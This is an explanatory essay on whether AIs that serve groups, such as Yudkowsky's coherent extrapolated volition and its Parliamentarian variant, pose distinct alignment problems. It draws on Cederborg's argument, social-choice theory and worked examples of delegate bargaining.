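# Group AIs as Alignment Targets: Can an AI That Serves a Collective Be Analysed Separately from One That Serves an Individual?

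## What it means for an AI to serve a group

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, but descriptions of the field often leave open which people. An AI may act for one person, a household, a company or, in the most ambitious proposals, everyone alive. The AI researcher Thomas Cederborg has argued since 2023 that AIs that act for a group are a separate class. He holds that building one is dangerous for the people it serves, and that habits of thought developed for an AI serving one person are misleading when applied to an AI serving a group.

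An AI that acts for one person, Steve, has to find out what he wants and then do it. It may misread him, and he may want something foolish, but he can object that the AI got him wrong. An AI that acts for a billion people, including Steve, has to deal with people who want different things and disagree about how to settle their disagreements. Some of them have wishes about Steve, such as that he give up his religion or stop smoking. Before the AI can act, it needs a procedure that turns a billion sets of wishes into one. If that procedure counts everyone equally, Steve's wishes make up a billionth of the input.

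### The basic terms

An *alignment target* is what an AI will pursue if its builders succeed, as distinct from the method they use to achieve this. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) applies the term to the range of futures that a system aims to create. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) uses it more narrowly, for a data structure that can be converted into an objective for optimising the AI. The broader sense is more useful for comparing proposals that nobody has built.

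Cederborg's targets are for a *Sovereign AI*, which acts on its goal in the world without waiting for instructions or approval. A chat assistant that answers when someone types is not sovereign. The difference matters to Steve because a sovereign AI has no approval step at which he or anyone else could stop it.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) takes the word *principal* from economics, where it means whoever delegates a task, such as an employer. For an AI, a principal is a person on whose behalf it acts, so Steve is a principal of the billion-person AI whether or not he asked for it. Even a commercial system today may have several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, the operator and the end user, and notes that their interests may conflict.

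A *utility function* describes what someone wants by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's wishes into one set of wishes or one decision. Take Steve and two neighbours, Ana and Ben, choosing between two plans for a shared garden, and assume that a 6 for one of them means as much as a 6 for another:

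| | Steve | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

Plan A wins under a majority vote and under the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's utility. Plan B wins under the Rawlsian rule, which ranks plans by how well the worst-off person does, even though everyone's wishes are the same in all three cases. Moving from B to A is not a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off by each person's own standard, because Steve would be worse off. A plan that gave Ana 7 and left the other two at 6 would be a Pareto improvement on B. Such changes get scarcer as groups grow, and Cederborg claims that for a very large group there are none, since anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for somebody.

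Korinek and Balwit review the classic reasons to doubt that any one rule for combining people's preferences is correct. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no rule based on people's rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions and always produce a consistent group ranking, unless it lets one person dictate. So whoever builds an AI for a group has to choose a rule, and that choice partly decides what counts as what the group wants.

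### Cederborg's class

Cederborg first defined a *Group AI* in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), as any AI that can in any way be described as doing what a group would like it to do. Cederborg includes every version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought further. He also includes the "majority vote AI" that Elon Musk once suggested in a tweet. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, January 2025) describes each such proposal as a mapping from billions of people to an entity that can be said to want things. A workable short definition of a Group AI is an AI whose goal is to do what a group of people wants, under some stated way of defining what the group wants. An *individual-serving AI* is one whose goal is to do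 what one particular person wants.

If everyone in the group agreed with Steve, a Group AI and Steve's own AI would do the same thing. Cederborg compares this to an AI built to maximise cheesecake, which would be hard to tell from a Group AI if everybody cared only about cheesecake. Which class an AI belongs to depends on what it would do when the group's members disagree.

"Group AI" is Cederborg's own term, and it has had little peer review. The argument appears in forum posts. The ThomasCederborg user page on LessWrong, a forum much used by people who work on AI alignment, lists eight posts between August 2023 and January 2025. Their scores range from 1 to 27 points, and two have no comments. The low scores suggest that few people have tried hard to refute the argument in public, though they are not evidence that it is wrong.

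The wider question of whom an AI should serve has had more attention, some of it earlier. A 2022 forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, argued that because people are not aligned with each other, an AI has no "humans in general" to align with. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026), a paper for a conference on fairness and accountability, treats the choice of principals as one of three sources of failure, alongside badly specified objectives and missing information. LaCroix argues that an AI can do almost perfectly on the other two and still serve one group at another's expense.

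### Whose wishes, and who bears the effects

Korinek and Balwit distinguish between direct and social alignment, a distinction that is easy to confuse with Cederborg's. An AI has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effect on anyone else. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system has direct alignment because it does what Mark wants, but it lacks social alignment because his goal leaves out the harm to his users and their country.

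That distinction depends on who bears the effects, while Cederborg's depends on whose wishes set the goal. An AI can therefore fall on either side of one distinction regardless of where it falls on the other. An AI that serves an individual would be socially aligned if that individual were a perfect altruist, although Korinek and Balwit warn that the altruist becomes a dictator as soon as his idea of what society wants differs from what it does want. A Group AI can be socially misaligned, for example if it serves a company's workers, shareholders and suppliers while ruining the town next door.

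Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal case in which society has a complete ranking of all the options and itself builds, runs and controls the AI. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment, with society as the operator. A Group AI that serves all of humanity comes close to this, and it meets their standard because its goal takes account of everyone the AI affects. Cederborg's worry still applies, because the rule counted Steve's loss but other people's wishes outweighed it.

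Korinek and Balwit do not think the ideal is attainable, so they propose a milder alternative. The AI would follow only those rankings on which society generally agrees, such as that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is bad. Where there is no such agreement, society's preferences would not guide it. They expect larger groups to agree on less. Such an AI would not carry out a bare majority's plans for Steve, but he would still have no defence against something that nearly everyone else wants.

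### Three claims in one

The statement that Group AIs can be analysed separately from AIs that serve an individual contains three claims, and a reader may accept one and reject the others.

1. Some conclusions hold for every Group AI, whatever its aggregation rule.
2. Conclusions about individual-serving AIs may fail for Group AIs.
3. Doing what a group wants may be bad for its members.

The claim about every Group AI is the most ambitious, and one good counterexample would refute it. The shared conclusion Cederborg proposes is that Steve has no meaningful say over what the AI comes to want for Steve. If that follows from the definition, nobody needs to inspect the rules one at a time. But the danger he draws from it depends on more than the definition. The AIs in his 2025 post take their goal from billions of people, have a very large ability to hurt Steve, and face no restriction on what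 they may do to him. A family's shared assistant fits the definition of a Group AI and has none of these features. Some proposals for humanity also restrict the AI. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would hold an AI to honesty and predictable rules even if an idealised humanity wanted otherwise. Cederborg therefore needs to establish a conclusion about every powerful and unrestricted Group AI that serves a very large group, which would still be a strong result.

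The Rawlsian rule, which puts the worst-off person first, is a weaker counterexample than it seems. If the AI takes people's utilities as given, the worst-off person may be someone who is miserable as long as his enemies are happy, and an AI following the rule would then act on his behalf.

The claim that conclusions may fail to carry over is much easier to prove. One failed inference is enough, and there is reason to expect some, because much of the field's work has considered one person at a time. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. Korinek and Balwit find the same focus in a well-known definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants; other definitions refer to "we" and "our"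 without saying who that is. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) raises a related doubt on different grounds. It rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and criticises assumptions that appear when the more solipsistic parts of alignment research turn to groups.

Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into finding out what the principal wants, conveying it to the machine, and getting the machine to turn it into the right actions. In their account, social alignment involves the same difficulties, and the key difference lies in finding out what is wanted. On that view, most of the engineering carries over from individuals to groups, and any separate analysis of Group AIs has to be justified by differences in how the goal is determined.

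The claim about harm to members conflicts with the main argument for building a Group AI at all. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* argues that choosing a target for an all-powerful system means choosing humanity's likely future, so if humanity ought to choose its own future, it must choose the target. It adds that any target that departs from the will of humanity risks suppressing humanity's power to choose. Every step treats humanity as a single chooser. Cederborg answers that a group and its members are as different in kind as a man and his cells. A man named Gregg might want to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind. An AI that obliged him would kill every cell in his body, and nobody would say it had misunderstood Gregg. The comparison shows that harm to the parts is possible, but not that it is likely, because cells have no wishes, whereas an aggregation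 rule has only the members' wishes to work from.

Cederborg claims that launching a powerful Group AI is a bad prospect for nearly any individual who gets no special influence over it, judged before anyone knows how things will turn out. This is stronger than saying that a Group AI would be bad for some members of the group, which is true in the same trivial way that elections are bad for some voters. The stronger claim could hold for Group AIs that follow some rules and not for those that follow others, in which case the danger would lie in particular Group AIs rather than in the class as a whole.

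### Assuming that the AI works

Cederborg calls his method Alignment Target Analysis. He supposes that the builders of a proposed Sovereign AI succeed completely, then asks what would happen. If the design needs each person's utility function, he assumes the AI has a perfect one for everybody. If delegates bargain on people's behalf, he assumes each delegate represents its person without error. Then he asks what sort of person would gain more than a fair share of influence, and how someone like Steve would fare. Steve need not be selfish to be vulnerable, because an AI trying to hurt him could harm whatever he cares about. Before counting a bad result against the target, Cederborg has to show that some other design avoids it, since otherwise the problem might lie in the situation rather than the proposal.

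The analysis assumes away accidents in building the AI so that any remaining harm can only come from the alignment target. If a Group AI hurts Steve because flawed training gave it a goal nobody intended, that is a reason to train it better, but it doesn't show whether the intended goal was good. The method therefore can't assess the danger from accidents, which Cederborg accepts include most of the ways a misaligned AI might cause human extinction. He compares his aim to finding a landmine at a particular spot, rather than proving that a path is safe.

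Other work also separates the target from the training. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* warns that people or AI systems could use money, rhetoric or hacking to hijack a weak target even without an "inner alignment failure", a gap between the goal the builders trained for and the goal the system acquired. LaCroix is more guarded, arguing that the three sources of misalignment can be analysed separately but reinforce each other in deployed systems. For example, police software that learns from biased arrest records has a bad objective, and this is hidden from the people it affects, who then have the least chance of correcting it. The method assumes perfect success, which leaves out these interactions, so it suits proposals better than products in use.

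Critics on LessWrong have questioned whether this analysis is worth the effort. One commenter on the 2025 post agreed that somebody should analyse alignment targets but thought these were the wrong ones, because developers are heading for AI that follows instructions and would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that an instruction-following AI could be a stage on the way to a Sovereign AI; the standard account of CEV begins with a limited AI and moves to the full version later. The commenter largely conceded this but still thought the nearer target deserved attention first. This objection concerns priorities and does not refute Cederborg's argument.

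A reviewer of the 2023 post expected the goals of a real superintelligence to be much less clean and open to analysis than the proposals Cederborg criticises. We can only assume that a target has been hit if we can say what it was. That is easy for a voting rule or a sum of utilities, but much harder for a system that learns from thousands of people's judgements, because its builders may have no exact statement of what they were aiming at.

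## Extrapolating one person's wishes and extrapolating humanity's

CEV is the best-known proposal for an AI that would serve all of humanity. It would work out what each person would want on reflection, then derive one course of action from billions of such results. Cederborg's argument concerns the second step.

### One person

A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page on which Yudkowsky set out his later thinking, introduces the idea with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but there is none, so you bring lemonade because you think they would have asked for it had they known what was there.

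*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition was for box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

Extrapolating a person's wishes is easiest when they lack only facts. On Arbital, Yudkowsky also imagines someone who wants revenge on a rival family and gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Another person campaigns to outlaw green shoes, then sees a printout of their own emotions and finds mostly bitterness towards the people who wear them. In a darker example from the 2004 paper, Fred decides to kill a man and explains that the man hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred,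 though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan.

The paper gives three rough measures of how far to trust a result. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, ranging from a wish they would readily agree with to one they would find incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as with someone who will complain whether or not you bring them a banana.

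Somebody has to define the procedure for extrapolating a person's wishes, and calling it "extrapolation" doesn't guarantee that the result reflects those wishes. A programmer could replace Fred with an imaginary potted plant and read his wishes from the waving of the leaves. Yudkowsky rejects this because Fred would object. He thinks a human friend should drop the matter if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he allows a superintelligence to look further ahead than a friend may.

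### Everybody

For a whole population, CEV adds the condition that the AI acts only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be killed by an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. An AI following CEV should therefore stop the paperclip maker but not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

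The 2004 paper calls this kind of agreement *coherence*. It rises when more people share a wish, hold it more strongly, or hold it on more settled grounds, and it falls when others oppose the wish. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks that is too little to justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably enough to justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

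Yudkowsky had reasons to expect some coherence. Many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation should reduce all of these. The procedure would also model people growing up together and influencing each other. Hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Nobody can run the calculation to check these expectations. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. On Arbital he is less ready to accept that answer. He argues that if nothing coheres anywhere, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should rethink it. But he warns them against trying a dozen definitions, because the first to pass would probably be the first whose remaining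 flaws were all hidden.

The protections for dissenters were weaker than the cheesecake example suggests. Before he published the paper, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused two uses of CEV, as a means for humanity to choose its future arrangements and as an arrangement to live under permanently. He moved the rules about coherence to the permanent arrangement. He reasoned that if the starting procedure required broad compromise, humanity might never agree to replace it, so a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite everything. He thought there was a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world.

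Yudkowsky thought that giving each person their own wish might be a good eventual outcome but a bad starting point. A collective process can later decide to give individuals separate control, but a system built out of separate individual wishes has no way to revise the rules for how those wishes interact, so the programmers' first guess would be permanent.

### Two kinds of mapping

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg describes both kinds of extrapolation as mappings that produce an entity that can be said to want things. When the AI extrapolates Steve, it also starts from such an entity, Steve himself. When it extrapolates humanity, it starts from billions of people who want different things and disagree about how to settle their disagreements. They have no joint wish until someone picks a rule for settling them, and that rule is part of the mapping.

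This affects who can object. If the AI gets Steve wrong, he can object that it has misrepresented wishes he already had. If it applies a strange rule to humanity, Steve or anyone else can object that the result is bad for them, but only the mind the rule has just created could object as humanity.

The difference between a person and a group also affects where a designer can begin. Suppose the first draft of the extrapolation changes nothing. For Steve, the output is Steve as he is today. An AI that served him on that basis would make mistakes, but it would work, and the designer could add knowledge a little at a time and see how he reacted. For humanity, the output is the crowd as it is today, which cannot tell an AI what to do. The designer has to begin with a rule for combining people's wishes, such as majority voting, a sum of utilities or some form of bargaining, and each rule produces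 a different group will. Cederborg concludes that it would be a remarkable coincidence if intuitions about extrapolating a person were also right for extrapolating humanity.

Cederborg thinks people miss this because they picture humanity's will as something that already exists and only needs to be described accurately. Yudkowsky mostly avoided that mistake. In 2004 he wrote that nobody can ask what humanity wants without a well-defined procedure to start from, that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He denied that CEV has any moral authority, and said that a population's volition might not match the best judgement of any individual in it. He was not troubled by the chance of several different endpoints, provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. Cederborg largely agrees with him about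 what the mapping is, but is troubled by how bad its results could be, because he thinks some of the endpoints are far worse than extinction.

A later analogy of Yudkowsky's comes closer to the mistake. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron could still agree to program an AI with the rules of probability and let it find the answer. Arbital suggests that people who disagree about values could likewise agree on CEV. But the electron has a mass whatever method the scientists choose. Yudkowsky himself doubts that everyone is asking the same moral question, and he falls back on an argument about bargaining. Before anyone knows the results, Alice has no good way to persuade Carol that the AI should extrapolate Alice rather than Bob, so they may as well agree to extrapolate everyone. On this argument, CEV is a treaty, which can be worth signing even if there is no prior will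 for it to represent. Steve still has to decide whether this particular treaty is worth the risk.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the terms of the treaty are obvious. People might demand equal weight for everyone alive, weight in proportion to present influence, or a share for the dead or for future generations, and none of these stands out so clearly that supporters of the others would give in. The commenter also imagined becoming dictator of the world and wanting to be fair. People would have good grounds to object whether the dictator divided all resources equally or did nothing.

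The rule cannot be completely arbitrary. If every extrapolated person wanted to stay alive and a rule produced an AI that killed them all, the rule would be a bad account of what they wanted, and we can say so without supposing a group mind. Complaints about how an AI represents humanity therefore make sense, but only where people agree, and among billions of people disagreement starts very early. CEV's policy of holding back when people disagree does not provide the neutral starting point that Cederborg says is missing, because it needs a threshold for how much agreement is enough, and that threshold is itself a rule for settling disagreements.

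Designers could also give one person a veto. Yudkowsky suggested a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Cederborg replies that the veto might fail, and that a project could add one to any target, so it does not help anyone choose between targets. The veto also does not represent humanity's wishes, since it depends on what one person can tolerate.

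### A man and his cells

In Cederborg's comparison, Gregg wants to upload his mind and leave no living cells behind. A second character, Bruce, sees that the AI's plan for Gregg would kill all of Gregg's cells, and concludes that the AI must have extrapolated Gregg's wishes wrongly. He looks for a method that extrapolates them correctly and keeps the cells alive. There may be no such method, because Gregg's wishes do not favour his cells. If Bruce cares about cells, he should design an AI to protect them. Cederborg thinks that people who keep repairing CEV are making Bruce's mistake. When a version of CEV turns out to hurt individuals, they look for a more accurate account of what humanity wants instead of designing an AI that is safe for individuals.

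The analogy shows that harm to Steve would not prove that the AI had misread the group. But it fits badly with Cederborg's own argument about mappings, because Gregg exists before anyone extrapolates him, and his wish to be uploaded did not come from polling his cells. The group case has no counterpart to Gregg, because a group's will is whatever the rule produces from its members' wishes. If most members badly want to live and be left in peace, many rules will reflect that.

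The danger to Steve therefore depends on what people want for each other and on what the rule does with those wishes. Cederborg thinks it is common to want others to suffer for its own sake, and gives the example of believing that heretics deserve eternal torture. In Yudkowsky's opposite example, Fred's wish to kill disappears when he understands himself. Nobody knows which case is more typical. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, which would be some 80 million people. The rest of humanity would probably outweigh them under the coherence rules of 2004, but the bargaining in Parliamentarian CEV would give them power far out of proportion to their numbers.

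### Juice for two, pizza for one

Yudkowsky answers the objection that a group has no will to serve by pointing out that people help groups all the time. Suppose two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. On Arbital, he suggests bringing one that both like, if there is one. Otherwise, he suggests finding a juice that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and using a coin flip or something similar to decide who wins. You can do this without treating the pair as a third person with its own wishes, because helping a group can mean helping its members as well as the situation allows.

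The coin is still a rule for settling disagreement. You could have favoured the thirstier person, or whoever lost last time, and they would have ended up with different drinks. We don't worry about this because little is at stake and each person cares only about their own drink. If each of them mainly wanted the other to go thirsty, no juice would suit both, and the winner of the toss would decide what happens to the loser. The juice example leaves out wishes about other people, which are the ones that endanger Steve.

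The gap between the two mappings also narrows from the other side, because one person can be nearly as disorderly as a crowd. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This is Condorcet's voting cycle inside one head. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help:

- offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks;
- work out which they would enjoy most;
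- explain to them that their preferences are circular, and do what they then ask;
- let them choose their own toppings and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned.

These could lead to different pizzas, and the person's existing preferences don't determine which method is right. Larger questions have the same problem. In the 2004 paper, possible future Freds with equally good educations would probably design different AIs. The LessWrong wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky applying the word "coherent" to a single extrapolated human. He says the AI should act only on the parts of that person's volition that fit together and keep options open elsewhere.

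Extrapolating one person's wishes therefore also requires choosing a rule, so Cederborg's contrast between individuals and groups is less sharp than he makes it. It still partly holds. The person with circular tastes can look at a menu, pick something and complain about it afterwards, so "change nothing" remains a usable first draft. This advantage shrinks as extrapolated wishes get further from the person's current ones. If Steve cannot understand an extrapolated wish today, his objection to it is weak evidence that the AI has got him wrong.

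The most defensible difference between extrapolating one person's wishes and extrapolating humanity's is who bears the loss when wishes conflict. When an AI settles a conflict among Steve's own wishes, he loses one thing he wants but gets another. When it settles a conflict between Steve and Ana, she may get what she wants while he bears the whole loss.

### Groups that can answer back

Cederborg writes about groups in general, but he overstates his case when the group is organised. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company, court or committee can be an agent with views of its own. Much of their argument relies on the *discursive dilemma*, a puzzle about combining judgements.

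In the shared garden example, Steve, Ana and Ben agree to cut down an old tree if and only if it is diseased and threatens the house.

| | Is it diseased? | Does it threaten the house? | Cut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each neighbour's are consistent. The majority accepts both reasons for cutting down the tree, accepts that together they settle the matter, and still votes to keep the tree. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all members equally, handle every question in the same way, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views.

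To act, the neighbours must give up either following the majority's wishes about the tree or having shared reasons for their decision. If they vote on the two reasons and follow the result, the tree comes down although two of the three want to keep it. They could instead vote only on whether to cut it down, without settling on shared reasons. If they make voting on reasons their standing procedure, and keep their later decisions consistent with it, the group will hold a view about the tree that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group's views can't simply be read off from its members' views, and that an organised group can be an agent in its own right without having some mysterious existence apart from the people in it.

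A group like this can object when someone misdescribes what it wants. If an AI wrongly reported that the neighbours' association had decided to keep the tree, the chair could produce the minutes to correct it. "Change nothing" also makes sense as a starting point, because the association already has a procedure for reaching decisions. Like Steve's own AI, an AI that serves the association starts from something that can already be said to want things. This doesn't make the members safe, and Ana and Ben still lose the tree.

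Humanity as a whole does not qualify because it has no standing procedure for forming views and correcting them, and the United Nations represents governments rather than people. The designers of CEV would therefore have to supply a way of settling disagreements. They might hope that extrapolated people who had grown up together would agree on a procedure themselves. Perhaps those people would, but the AI would still need a test, chosen beforehand, of whether they had agreed.

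The dilemma is also a problem for the coherence filter. Two-thirds of the neighbours accept that the tree is diseased, two-thirds accept that it threatens the house, and two-thirds want to keep it. An AI that acted on anything with two-thirds support would have contradictory instructions. Requiring more than two-thirds support solves the problem. Each consistent person must reject at least one of the three statements, so the three levels of support add up to at most 200% and cannot all be above two-thirds. For ten statements that cannot all hold together, the same reasoning requires support above 90%. Requiring near-unanimity can keep CEV's instructions consistent, but it will leave the AI little to act on.

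### CEV among its proponents now

No prominent supporter of CEV proposes building it soon. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes it as a goal for people who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence with a complicated target. He argues against trying it first because the AI would act on its own with no natural end to its task, the goal refers back to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define without building in value judgments. He suggests that rival parties could agree in advance to build CEV after a first, limited AI. In a 2023 note accepting Cederborg's criticism of Parliamentarian CEV, he adds that CEV was probably a bad thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

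Yudkowsky has not given up on CEV. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, presents it as their attempt to answer the question in its title. They recommend extrapolating the wishes of all living humans because they see this as the obvious default on which people who disagree could settle, and they don't claim that it is ideal. They aim only to solve enough problems that the result is unlikely to be catastrophic. They also regard the whole topic as a distraction today, because nobody can yet reliably give an AI any chosen goal, and they want governments to halt work on superintelligence regardless of anyone's view of CEV.

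Some LessWrong users have nonetheless believed that Yudkowsky disowned CEV almost as soon as he proposed it. The belief can be traced to an earlier copy of the LessWrong wiki page, which stated that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after publishing it in 2004. The version last edited on 17 April 2026 has no such sentence. Yudkowsky did exclaim in the paper that it was already obsolete, but he was referring to his confusion between a starting procedure and a permanent arrangement, which he went on to correct. He also warned that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005, but the Arbital page and the 2025 supplement show that he did not. In a recent argument on LessWrong, a user who had said that he disavowed CEV withdrew the claim when others objected.

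The meaning of "CEV" has drifted. According to LessWrong, people often use the term for what an idealised version of one person would want, with no reference to humanity or to building an AI. The LessWrong user habryka's April 2026 post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* uses it this way. A current claim about "CEV" may therefore concern extrapolating one person's wishes or humanity's, and an argument that one man's extrapolated wishes would be tolerable does not carry over to a rule for combining everyone's.

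## A parliament of delegates that bargains over what the AI does

CEV needs a rule for settling disagreements among billions of extrapolated people. Yudkowsky borrowed one that philosophers had designed to help a single person make up their mind. In *Parliamentarian CEV*, each living person has a delegate who represents what that person would want on reflection. The delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI does.

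### From one undecided person to everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates trade support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. If someone gives utilitarianism a 10% chance of being right and egoism 90%, the egoist delegates get their way on most things, but the utilitarian delegates can give up their influence everywhere else in return for something they think extremely important. Bostrom imagines this person donating part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise living selfishly.

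The egoist delegates would have no reason to make such a deal if they knew that a majority could decide everything. Bostrom therefore has them act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that a plan with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact the plan with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this. Minorities then have something to bargain with, and the person never has to follow an unpopular plan that won by luck.

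Yudkowsky reused the parliament for CEV on Arbital in 2016, with delegates representing people instead of theories. He liked it because it takes account of how much people care about an issue. He thought that vegans, for example, should not have to seize control of the AI to make sure it protects animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone, so a small group that strongly objected could spend its influence on this issue and win.

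Bostrom's sketch was a few paragraphs long. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked it out more fully, again for one person. In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She divides her belief among four theories, so her parliament of 100 has four groups of delegates:

| Delegates | What their theory cares about | Dish they would choose |
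|---|---|---|
| 40 | Human welfare only | Pork pie |
| 30 | Humans and other vertebrates, including pigs | Linguine |
| 10 | All animals, including clams | Lentil curry |
| 20 | Never eating pork | Linguine or curry |

The bargaining runs as follows.

1. Each delegate considers what will happen without a deal. The 40 human-welfare delegates will vote for pork pie, so everyone believes that it has a 40% chance of winning.
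2. The other 60 strongly object to pork pie, and ten of them object to clams as well. They look for a dish that they can persuade the others to accept.
3. Lentil curry is few delegates' favourite, but nobody strongly objects to it. The human-welfare delegates would lose only a little of Kira's enjoyment by switching.
4. The delegates agree on the curry and vote for it.

Newberry and Ord think this is the most plausible result, though the example doesn't contain enough detail to prove it. The supposed lottery matters most to the ten delegates who object to clams, because the 50 delegates who accept linguine could ignore them if everyone knew that the largest bloc would win.

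If the delegates reach no deals, each votes for their own favourite, and a lottery weighted by votes is equivalent to picking one delegate at random to decide everything. This is the *random-dictator baseline*. Newberry and Ord avoid the name for their method as a whole, because a delegate who has struck a bargain may vote for a compromise. Delegates still judge every offer against the baseline, because it is what they expect if bargaining fails.

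Newberry and Ord argue that the procedure resists fanaticism. A theory's number of delegates depends only on how probable it is, so its delegates gain no extra influence by claiming that every decision is enormously important. This protects Kira against delegates who exaggerate their own theory's stakes, but not against delegates who can raise the stakes for everyone else.

### What one per cent can demand

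Cederborg pointed out this weakness in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates believe that these few votes might win the lottery, and that they can prevent this only by offering the fanatics a lesser punishment that everybody votes for. So delegates who represent the heretics perfectly still vote to have them punished.

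Yudkowsky restated the problem with numbers in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves. Everyone else values heaven at +1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. Without a deal, an ordinary delegate expects a 99% chance that the lottery picks someone who will create heaven, and a 1% chance that it picks someone who will create hell:

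0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

A deal that leaves ordinary people with nothing is worth 0 to them, which is slightly better than −0.01. Their delegates would therefore agree to let the cruel 1% use all the world's resources for anything except creating hell.

More generally, if a share *p* of people are cruel and hell is *H* times as bad as heaven is good, the ordinary delegate's baseline is (1 − *p*) − *pH*. This falls below zero when *H* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If 1% of people are cruel, the threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so Yudkowsky's figure of 100 just exceeds it. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested a smaller version in which five people, one of them a sadist, have to choose between cake and spanking. The threshold in that case is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

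Milder threats also work, though less well. If hell is only 10 times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. Ordinary delegates will then accept any deal that leaves them at least 89% of heaven. If the value of heaven rises in proportion to the resources spent on it, the cruel 1% can demand up to 11% of all resources, which is 11 times their share of the population. In general they can demand up to *p*(1 + *H*) of the total:

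| How bad hell is, compared with how good heaven is | Most that 1 person in 100 can demand | Most that 1 person in 1,000 can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 times | Everything | 10.1% |
| 1,000 times | Everything, and some punishment | Everything |

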